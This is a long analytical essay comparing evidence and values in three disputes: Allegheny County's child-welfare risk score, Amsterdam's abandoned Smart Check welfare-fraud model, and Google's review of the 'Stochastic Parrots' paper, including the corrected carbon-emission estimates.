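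On 19 April 2022, days before the conference where the researchers were to present the paper, the county told them that it used different data for its own analyses. Among other problems, the researchers' file sometimes listed one child under several identity numbers. The county sent a new dataset on 27 April, and two days later the researchers published the results of rerunning everything. These are the new figures, from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*:

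| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held in the second analysis, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers who used it, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent. In the second, it was less accurate, by 48.4 to 50.4 per cent, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better. They had also warned that accuracy is hard to measure here. If workers dismiss a report that the tool would have flagged for investigation, nobody learns what an investigation would have found. Workers also said they were trying to judge children's immediate safety as well as long-term risk, so scoring them on whether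 children were later removed from home doesn't test the judgement they were making.

To explain the smaller gap, the researchers observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in July 2021. Many said the tool scored families with long public records too high. In one case, a family scored 20, the maximum, largely because of earlier reports and heavy use of mental health services. The caseworker wanted to dismiss the report because the child was already in custody and investigating the home would achieve nothing. Since Black families have more public records on average, decisions like this would narrow the racial gap even if the worker never thought about race.

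This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the figures. The interviews took place three years after the decisions, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers had also shown workers the racial figures before asking about them, which encourages people to find a flattering reason for a result they hadn't noticed.

The county had said that the tool made decisions less racially unequal. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain account by one of the researchers, examines how a tool with more unequal recommendations could have this effect. An invented example shows that it is possible. Suppose 70 of 100 Black children and 50 of 100 white children have high scores. Investigating every high-scoring child would produce a gap of 20 percentage points. Before the tool, workers investigate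 60 per cent of Black children and 50 per cent of white children, whatever their risk, so the gap is 10 points. With the tool, they investigate 60 per cent of high-scoring children and 40 per cent of the rest, regardless of race. That comes to 54 Black children and 50 white children, a gap of 4 points.

So the county's and the researchers' claims don't conflict. The county compared workers' decisions with and without the tool, while Cheng and colleagues mainly compared workers' decisions to those the tool would have made alone. Whether adoption narrowed the gap is a separate question, and the corrected figures show a change of less than one point.

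### Before and after adoption

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) conducted the first evaluation that the county commissioned, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*. They counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, and a dismissal as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, they found better accuracy for white children and no noticeable gain in consistency between screeners. Cheng and colleagues add that the racial gap in investigations shrank while the gap in accuracy may have grown. The county could therefore cite the evaluation as evidence of more equal treatment, and a critic could cite it as evidence of less equal treatment.

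The pair's second evaluation compared about 31,000 children reported before the county adopted the tool with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), reports that screeners investigated fewer low-risk and more high-risk children. The racial gap in investigations fell by 32 per cent, and there was suggestive evidence that the gap in removals had disappeared. But more than half of the later period was during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the county had changed other policies. The summary therefore attributes the results to "the AFST and surrounding policy and practice changes".

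Rittenhouse and others dealt with this problem by using reports that the tool could not affect as a comparison. As the county's review describes it, their method subtracts the change in those reports from the change in reports where screeners used the tool. For example, if the racial gap in removals fell by 4 points where screeners used the tool and by 1 point where they didn't, the estimated effect would be 3 points. This works only if the two gaps would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which nobody can check directly. They estimated that the tool cut the gap in investigations of the highest-risk children from 10.6 to 1.8 points. Among children whose families the agency investigated, the gap in removals fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points.

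These results look much better than the change of less than one point in the corrected figures, but they measure something different. The corrected figures cover all children in the tool's first two years, while the later studies mostly compare Black and white children with similar scores, in later years and with newer versions of the tool. A county could treat children with the same score alike and still investigate many more Black children, because more of them score high.

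Whether that would be fair depends on the scores. If the records exaggerate the danger in Black homes, equal treatment at equal scores repeats the error, much as equal treatment at equal predicted costs did in the hospital case. Studies that adjust for the score can't rule this out.

The evaluations also contradict each other on how often the agency opens a case to provide services after an investigation. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the share of investigations leading to an open case fell by 20 per cent, while Rittenhouse and others found that it rose. In its review, the county interprets the rise as a sign of better targeting but calls the fall inconclusive, because cases opened in response to abuse reports had fallen by a similar amount. That caution is sensible, but the rise could also have come from other policies, and the county concedes that the result may depend on the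 period and the method.

### An audit of the design

For *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group obtained the model's weights and nearly all of its training data, then recalculated scores under different designs. They treated choices such as how to combine siblings' scores as policy decisions, though developers usually describe such choices as technical.

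They describe a hypothetical family whose children score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the child who scores 5, but the county labels the whole household high-risk. In the developers' test data, this rule would have labelled 33 per cent of Black households and 20 per cent of others high-risk. Household size doesn't explain the difference, since Black households also scored higher than others with the same number of children. The county assesses every child in a reported household, and did so before it had the tool, but it could have shown screeners each child's score.

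The auditors also retrained the model without juvenile probation records. About 27 per cent of Black households had such a record, compared with 9 per cent of other households, and a record of any age counted against the whole household. Without these records, the model's accuracy at ranking children, measured in the same way as for COMPAS, fell only from 73.9 to 73.7 per cent. Removing mental health and addiction records also made little difference to accuracy. Yet in pairs of people whose records were otherwise identical, those linked to an alleged perpetrator with a history of mental health or addiction treatment scored up to 3 points higher.

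Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, told the ABA Journal in *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that parents' mental health and substance use are important risk factors, and that she knew of no child-welfare risk assessment that leaves them out. This is compatible with the audit. A parent's addiction may well put a child at risk, but the model can probably predict much of that risk from earlier reports about the family. The audit also doesn't show whether the smaller model would miss a few serious cases, because its measure of accuracy averages over all children and a tiny overall change could include such cases.

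An audit like this can show that the county had alternatives and roughly how much accuracy it would lose by using them, but not what screeners did with the scores or whether any child was safer. The auditors say their measurements are not meant to decide whether the tool is "fair", because the tool predicts the agency's own actions and can influence them.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran the only study discussed here that randomly assigned access to a score. The two economists worked with a Colorado county, which Allegheny's review identifies as Larimer, and studied a tool from the same group of developers. The tool scores children from 1 to 20 by their risk of removal, and a child who scores 20 has about a 48 per cent chance of being removed. Most of its predictive power comes from the family's earlier contact with child welfare, and it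 does not use the current allegation.

In this county, teams of about five social workers discuss each report and must agree on what to do. From November 2020 to March 2022, a computer randomly decided which families' scores the teams could see. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children, and teams recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

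Grimon and Mills then obtained hospital records from across the state, which are much better evidence of harm than the agency's own decisions. They combined six counts, including injuries, emergency admissions and visits involving drugs, into one index. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations, about a ninth of the 0.46 standard deviation gap between children removed from home during the trial and the rest. Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children.

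The evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. If the tool did nothing, chance would produce a difference in injuries at least this large in about 7 trials out of 100 (p = 0.068), and a difference in the index at least as large as the one observed in just under 5 (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes before the trial but not the way of combining them, and one alternative gave a weaker result. They detected no effect on removals or new reports, but the trial was too small to reveal even a sizeable change in removals. When a fault hid the score from teams that should have seen it, children fared about as they did in the control group, which supports their results.

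The trial provides weaker evidence about race, because only about 170 of the children were Black. Without the tool, low-scoring Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children, while with it the rates were similar. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

In a summary based on an earlier draft of the study, Allegheny County credits the trial with closing 56 per cent of the racial gap in hospital visits and calls the result statistically significant. In the February 2026 version, Grimon and Mills report that the reductions in harm disparities are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and explain that a mistake with a statistical command had made an earlier test look highly significant.

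The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. Their notes suggest that a quick summary of a family's history left more time to discuss what had changed at home. The Colorado teams seem to have made better decisions without following the scores, which fits Wildeman's finding that caseworkers seldom do. But this also makes the trial poor evidence for Allegheny's defaults, which push screeners to investigate families with high scores. The Colorado tool had no such defaults, and the county that tested it was 92 per cent white.

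### Safer children and fairly treated families

If the trial's results hold, a score can protect children, but that doesn't show that the county treats families justly. Grimon and Mills counted children's hospital visits but did not measure how an investigation affects a parent who did nothing wrong. The ACLU's audit describes burdens on families but contains no evidence about injuries to children. Someone who accepted every result in both would still have to decide how much intrusion into innocent families is justified to prevent one child's injury.

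In its review, the county sometimes treats an objection about justice as a mistake about facts. Stapleton and colleagues held seven discussion groups with 35 parents, social workers, lawyers and others. Participants feared that such tools perpetuate racism. They also said that the money would do more good if it went to families, and that affected families should have more say. The department replies in the review that these concerns "did not appear justified", and notes that nobody had shown participants the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to the first objection, but a smaller racial gap wouldn't show that the money was well spent or that parents had more say.

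Misunderstanding also occurs in the other direction. In April 2022 the Associated Press (AP) reported on racial disparities in the tool, drawing on work by Cheng and colleagues. The county complained of errors, and its website lists a response from the university researchers to inaccuracies in the AP's account of their work.

These disagreements don't divide neatly by discipline. Economists ran the trial, computer scientists conducted many of the interviews, and a civil liberties group retrained the model.

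### The federal inquiry and the tool today

Several people filed civil rights complaints about the tool in autumn 2022, according to an AP story carried by WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station. One complaint concerned Andrew and Lauren Hackney. The county took their seven-month-old daughter into custody after they brought her to hospital with dehydration. Lauren has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and Andrew has lasting damage from a stroke. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, told the ABA Journal that the Justice Department opened an investigation in February 2023 into possible disability discrimination. The department declined to comment, and the journal's report, from the winter of 2023–24, gives no outcome.

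Frank also said a caseworker told the Hackneys, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The county says caseworkers never see the score. The agency's access logs might settle this factual disagreement. Even if the caseworker said this, the score may not have influenced the removal, which needs a judge's order.

Oregon dropped a similar tool in 2022, but Allegheny County's website still described its own as in use in late 2026. On its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the county's Department of Human Services now says that the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Earlier descriptions referred to removal from home instead. The page doesn't mention any change in what the model predicts. If only the wording has changed, the department is now describing a prediction of removal from home as a prediction of harm.

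### What would change their minds

Neither the county nor the ACLU has said what result would make it abandon its position, but both have given hints. Two ethicists who reviewed the tool for the county approved it largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives. Good evidence that unaided screeners predict harm as well as the tool does would remove that reason. The ACLU's auditors offered to adjust their analysis if the county supplied facts they lacked. They asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received no reply when they published. They also wrote that a model can look fair on every metric and still make an oppressive system worse, so better metrics alone would not persuade them.

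Researchers changed their minds most clearly when they received new data or found their own mistakes. Cheng and colleagues withdrew their conclusion about accuracy within days of getting the county's file, and Grimon and Mills corrected a result that had favoured the tool.

The dispute over probation and mental health records could be tested in a similar way. The county could randomly assign screeners to see scores from a model with those records or from one without them, then compare children's injuries and the number of families investigated. Putnam-Hornstein's view suggests that including the records would protect more children, while the ACLU's audit suggests that little would be lost without them. The trial would have to be large, because Grimon and Mills, with 4,681 children, could only just detect the effect of having a score at all, and the difference in effect between two similar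 scores is probably much smaller.

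## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: repairing a system or refusing to build it

Allegheny County has kept its risk score through ten years of criticism. Amsterdam built a model for a similar purpose, choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city spent about four years on the model, called Smart Check, and dropped it in November 2023 after a pilot of a few months. It had followed most of the published advice on fair AI. It tested the model for bias, corrected much of the bias it found, and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, who told the city to stop.

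Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Their main article is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests and sent back the totals.

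### What the city hoped for

Amsterdam wanted to do better than the Dutch government, which had resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or migrants' children, and an algorithm had helped select them.

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads every welfare application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that in those cases the city had "wrongly harassed people". The city hoped a model would send fewer people to investigators, and that a larger share of the investigations would find errors. It also projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

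Applicants who receive too much money have to pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

### Four ways to count a wrong flag

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets people see how each feature affects a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 would go to investigators.

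The model learned the label "investigation-worthy" from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who runs a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, pointed out that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to flag people in that group.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

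| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

ProPublica's case against COMPAS relied on the measure in the third row. Northpointe's defence in effect relied on the one in the fourth row, and by that measure Smart Check treated Dutch applicants worse. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted every group to carry an equal share of needless investigations.

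That choice protects innocent people less evenly than it seems. The figures imply that 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants needed no investigation, but only 40 of every 100 non-Dutch ones. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure in the second row to 13.7 per cent, the model would still have wrongly flagged 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26 per cent of the Dutch ones.

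### Testing and reweighting

In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of past applications, and staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

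The city measured its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of about 50 cases worth investigating. Weighting the other 60 Western cases by 0.83 and the other 40 non-Western cases by 1.25 brings those totals to about 50 too. A model trained on the reweighted data is less likely, for example, to treat a long list of addresses as a sign that someone should be investigated merely because migrants tend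 to have one.

On the past applications, the correction nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The city's tests also found the model 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, so the gap between men and women remained. The gap between full-time parents and people without children grew, and so did the gap between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, because a more accurate model could come closer to several fairness standards at once, even if, as with COMPAS, it couldn't meet them all.

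The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also carried out human rights and data protection assessments. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, was not persuaded. He warned that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against migrant women, and that if the city corrected for that too, the model could still discriminate against migrant women in certain postcodes.

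### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, this time with real consequences. The errors moved to different groups:

| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, past applications | About equal | Men |
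| Corrected model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Accounts of the pilot conflict on whether the model did better than caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed one. The city wrote on its research platform, Open Research Amsterdam, that the model "appeared to perform better" and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Its partners' article, however, says that a human also reviewed each application. The reporters also relied on totals from the city that did not exactly match its earlier bias report. Their finding that investigations rose is more convincing than the city's account, because a flaw in the training data would explain it.

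The city called its analysis of bias inconclusive, which is compatible with the reporters' figures. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. With 1,600 applications, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

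### Why the correction didn't carry over

More than half of the cases in the training data were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Suppose that having four recorded addresses is three times as common in investigation-worthy cases as in the rest. If half of all cases are investigation-worthy, an applicant with four addresses has a 75 per cent chance of being one of them. If only 7 per cent are, her chance is 18 per cent. A model trained on data in which half the cases are investigation-worthy would still give her a score of 0.75, well above the threshold.

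A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but that wouldn't explain why the errors moved from one group to another. Reweighting changes how much a model relies on each feature, and the errors are balanced only for people who resemble those in the old data. Suppose reweighting made the model rely less on addresses and more on irregular income. If many Dutch freelancers applied the following summer, the model would wrongly flag more Dutch people, even though it had passed its test.

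Lighthouse Reports could not establish what happened. But the correction can't be the whole explanation, because the corrected model was still harder on men when the city tested it on past applications, and the errors later shifted from men to women. Unless that reversal was due to chance, either the applicants had changed or the staff who checked the flags were judging them differently.

The training data also came only from past investigations, so they excluded everyone officials had never investigated. The direct remedy would be to investigate applicants at random and train the model on the results. *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) reports that Dutch municipalities already use some random checks when they re-examine people on welfare. But random checks would mean investigating more people without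 any reason to suspect them, which is close to what the welfare recipients were protesting.

### The case against building it

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the project to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "should be discontinued". The city didn't find bias in the first model until about two months later, so the error rates can't have been the council's reason.

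The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of risk. It thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control. Members of the elected city council later made a similar complaint. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

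The developers removed age and some other features in response to the first objection, but no choice of features could have answered the other two. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said that "everyone was against it" from the start. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind prices, the paperwork for every change in a recipient's life, and officials' distrust of recipients. The trade union federation FNV (2021) had made a similar argument about risk profiling in general. It wrote that treating citizens with prejudice is unacceptable even if nobody wrongly loses a benefit, and that audit guidelines mostly check whether the data are correct.

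De Zwart also thought no technical change could save the project. He questioned whether a government may use records of past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Amsterdam has had something close to this since 2022. The Algorithm Register's *DIAfragma* describes a tool that combines data on low-income households so that everyone eligible for the city's poverty schemes can use them.

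### The case for a tested model

The officials' best argument was that applicants already faced suspicion from people whose judgement nobody had checked. Until 2007 the welfare department had visited every applicant at home. The city's figures showed that caseworkers were biased, and a model is easier to test and adjust than a few dozen people's hunches. In Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city says the model only advised, and that employees checked each flag before anyone began a full investigation.

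Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it also meant choosing the caseworkers, who have their own biases. The consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human beings. When reporters raised the caseworkers' bias with van der Vliet, she replied that her group had "always said that". The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by the time the reporters wrote their article.

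This is a strong argument against keeping the caseworkers' screening as it is, but the Participation Council didn't want that either. It would have preferred the city to suspect fewer people rather than spread its suspicion more evenly.

### What the failure proved

De Koning and others on the project thought the results justified about another year of testing. Bodaar decided it was too early to use AI for this purpose, and said of trying again, "Niente, zero, nada." De Zwart took the results as confirmation that the idea had been wrong from the beginning. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

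The pilot is poor evidence that no such model can be fair. It tested one model for a few months, and that model was trained on unrepresentative cases and used a threshold that was probably too low. But the pilot is even weaker evidence for continuing the project, since the developers had expected to solve these problems before the model affected anyone. Their correction met its target on old data, as the repaired hospital score did, and they learned that this wasn't enough. The pilot also supported one of de Zwart's practical objections, that the city had not shown it needed the model.

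The result has little bearing on the Participation Council's main objection. If the pilot had gone perfectly, errors would have been equal in every group, and fewer needless investigations would have weakened the charge that the model was disproportionate. But the city would still have been scoring every applicant as a possible risk. The developers could have accepted that objection and still preferred the model to the caseworkers.

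Some of the disagreement was about words. The council counted only fraud, while the city was also looking for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt, so the 3 per cent figure understates what the city hoped to find. De Koning may also have misread his critics when he attributed their opposition to "too much emotion" and fear of another scandal. But the two sides met three times, and the developers understood the council well enough to change the model. Both sides agreed that old data can reflect old prejudices and that investigations hurt innocent people, but they still disagreed about who had the right to decide and whether to compare the model with the existing checks or with a system that checked fewer people. The opponents were mainly people on welfare, their advocates and a former gym teacher who had led a digital rights organisation, rather than social scientists.

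The city now lists the project in Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, which credits the council with "valuable input" but omits its advice to stop. The city's fuller account includes that advice. The council had advised against building the model, but for more than a year the city treated this mainly as advice on how to build it.

### Dutch policy since the pilot

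Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The city's official notice says an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A new advisory council with up to twelve seats has replaced it. Under an amendment of October 2025, at least six of those seats go to clients or representatives of their organisations. But the council's rules bar former members of the old council from joining (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), so van der Vliet and her colleagues can't bring what they learned to the next project.

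National policy mostly concerns how to profile people, not whether to do it. European privacy law bans decisions based solely on profiling if they significantly affect someone, unless national law allows them. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised that public bodies could profile people without a specific law if they met five conditions:

- They have investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it.
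- They check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- A person makes a meaningful judgement before the profiling has consequences.
- The profiling has no other significant effects automatically.
- The people affected can find out about it.

The cabinet adopted this advice. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, objects that parts of it are hard to reconcile with the ban and that it overlooks further requirements in European human rights law. Smart Check was designed with most of the advice's safeguards in mind, but it most clearly failed the first condition. If the city had met that condition too, the advice would have allowed a system that the Participation Council considered a violation of basic rights.

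The condition about informing people may be the hardest to meet. Bits of Freedom (2025), the organisation de Zwart used to lead, examined the ten largest Dutch municipalities, including Amsterdam, and found that they told residents too little about their algorithms. The national human rights assessment that Amsterdam had used for Smart Check now has a second version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), which marks the questions that correspond to the fundamental rights assessment in the EU's AI Act.

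Amsterdam has also promised to change how it enforces the rules. In a policy document, Gemeente Amsterdam says it will distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and unintentional mistakes. This is closer to what the recipients had asked for than any adjustment to the model was. But the city is limited in how much it can change. A spokesperson told the reporters that the national welfare system itself "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish".

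## Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper: standards of evidence or company interest

Amsterdam's officials and the welfare recipients who opposed them were fairly open about what they wanted, but people with money or a reputation at stake may prefer to present a quarrel over interests as one over evidence. The main rival to the idea that researchers talk past each other is that interests and power cause the disputes, and arguments about evidence follow. The best-known example is from late 2020, when Google told some of its researchers to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models and said the work wasn't good enough. Google was already using one of these models in its search engine (Fortune, 2020).

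### Four arguments about language models

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models can be too big. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, where her co-author Angelina McMillan-Major was a graduate student. Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, and had argued with LeCun about PULSE in the summer of 2020. The paper brought together earlier research on energy, training data, meaning and trust, and reported no new experiments.

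"Stochastic Parrots" cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and others that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. It also asked whether people in the Maldives, which rising seas may flood by 2100, should bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, the islands' language.

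"Stochastic Parrots" argued that the training data were too large for anyone to know what was in them, and that size didn't make them representative. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men. Another dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 mostly sexual words, which removed pornography but also pages on which gay people talk about themselves. Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as a project can afford to document.

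"Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from the argument that a language model learns only from the form of text and has no access to what the words mean, so it strings them together by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The paper also argues that models passed tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions.

People trust fluent text because they are used to it coming from a person who means something by it and takes responsibility for it. "Stochastic Parrots" gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

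### Two accounts of the review

Google's researchers need the company's approval before they publish. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from Gebru to colleagues and one to staff from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Dean wrote that the team shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for their comments. The reviewers then found that it "ignored too much relevant research" on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias.

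Gebru wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment and had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the project before anyone started writing. Her account and Google's could both be true if the draft circulated widely but entered formal review late.

Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that in late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google researchers' names from it by the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia sent Gebru's manager a list of objections and told him to share it with Gebru only by reading it aloud. According to Gebru's notes, the reviewers thought the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and said Google had designed its own uses of the models to avoid the problems. Gebru wrote six pages in reply and asked how she could revise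 the paper.

On 1 December Gebru offered to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process. If Google refused, she would leave after she had time to prepare her team. The same day she wrote to a mailing list for women at Google's main AI lab that the company was "silencing marginalized voices". The next evening Kacholia rejected the offer and ended her employment, citing parts of her email to the list.

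Google says that Gebru resigned, and Gebru says that Google fired her. They disagree little about the events themselves. Gebru had said she would leave later if Google refused her terms and, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her holiday. Google refused her terms and made her leave at once. The choice of word still matters, because accepting a resignation sounds much better than dismissing a critic.

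Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken security rules and copied confidential documents out of the company. The published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and according to its acknowledgements, an employer made some of the seven authors remove their names.

### The carbon figures

Dean's objection about energy was partly about a question of fact. Strubell and others had estimated the emissions from a neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of model designs and keeps the best. Google researchers had run the search, and Strubell's team had to work from their published description. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, including Dean and the researchers who had run the search, redid the calculation with Google's own records in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021).

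Google searched with a small stand-in model and scaled up only the winners. Strubell and others assumed that each of the search's 979 million training steps trained a full-size model on eight chips, which would have needed about 2.2 million chip-hours. Using a smaller model cut the computing per step by a factor of 2.3, and processing less text at once cut it by a further factor of eight. On the same kind of chip, the search would have needed fewer than 120,000 chip-hours.

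| Assumptions | Emissions (CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|
| Full-size model, standard chips, average American data centre | 284 tonnes |
| Small model, same chips and data centre | 15.2 tonnes |
| Small model, Google's own chips and data centre | 3.2 tonnes |

Patterson and colleagues say the estimate was 88 times too high for Google. A factor of 18.7 came from the misunderstanding about the small model. The remaining factor of nearly five arose because Strubell and colleagues had estimated the search's emissions in an average data centre, and Google's chips and buildings were more efficient.

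That is still a big mistake, and Bender and colleagues repeated it. But they couldn't have cited the correction, which came out in April 2021, a month after their paper and more than four months after Google told them to withdraw it. Patterson and colleagues concede that the details needed to get the figure right were scattered through the original description. If somebody at Google had noticed the error by November, they could have given Gebru the correction in one sentence.

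The correction also weakened the example more than the argument. Patterson and colleagues themselves estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the mistaken figure. They thanked Strubell for her suggestions and supported her team's call for researchers to report the resources used in training. But they also calculated that training four of Google's large models took less than 0.005 per cent of the energy the company used in 2019.

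Later figures support both sides. A follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), reported that good practice could cut the emissions from training one kind of model 65-fold. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. That figure excludes training, and a median gives little information about the longest and most energy-intensive requests.

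Data centres' total electricity use has still grown. Patterson and colleagues had written that the "long-feared explosion of datacenter energy usage has not materialized", citing growth of 6 per cent since 2010. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and that their use had grown by about 12 per cent a year over the previous five years. Much of that is unrelated to AI, but efficiency clearly hasn't kept the total down. Gebru, who now runs her own research institute, still criticises the environmental toll of AI data centres and says they aren't really necessary, according to Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026).

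### Whether a critique has to be balanced

Dean's complaint about missing research on bias is harder to settle, because researchers disagree about how fully a critical paper must present the other side. Yoav Goldberg, a researcher outside Google who had shown how much gender bias remains after "debiasing", made a similar complaint. His *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) endorsed most of the paper but called it one-sided. He thought Bender and colleagues assumed that a model should reflect the world as it ought to be. Some people have good reasons to want a model that reflects its training text, slurs included. A program that filters abuse has to recognise it, and a historian may want a model that keeps the prejudices of its period.

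A reader posting as jvasilakes replied that nobody asks researchers who assume bigger models are better to present the opposing view, so demanding this of critics puts minority opinions at a disadvantage. I think jvasilakes is right about balance.

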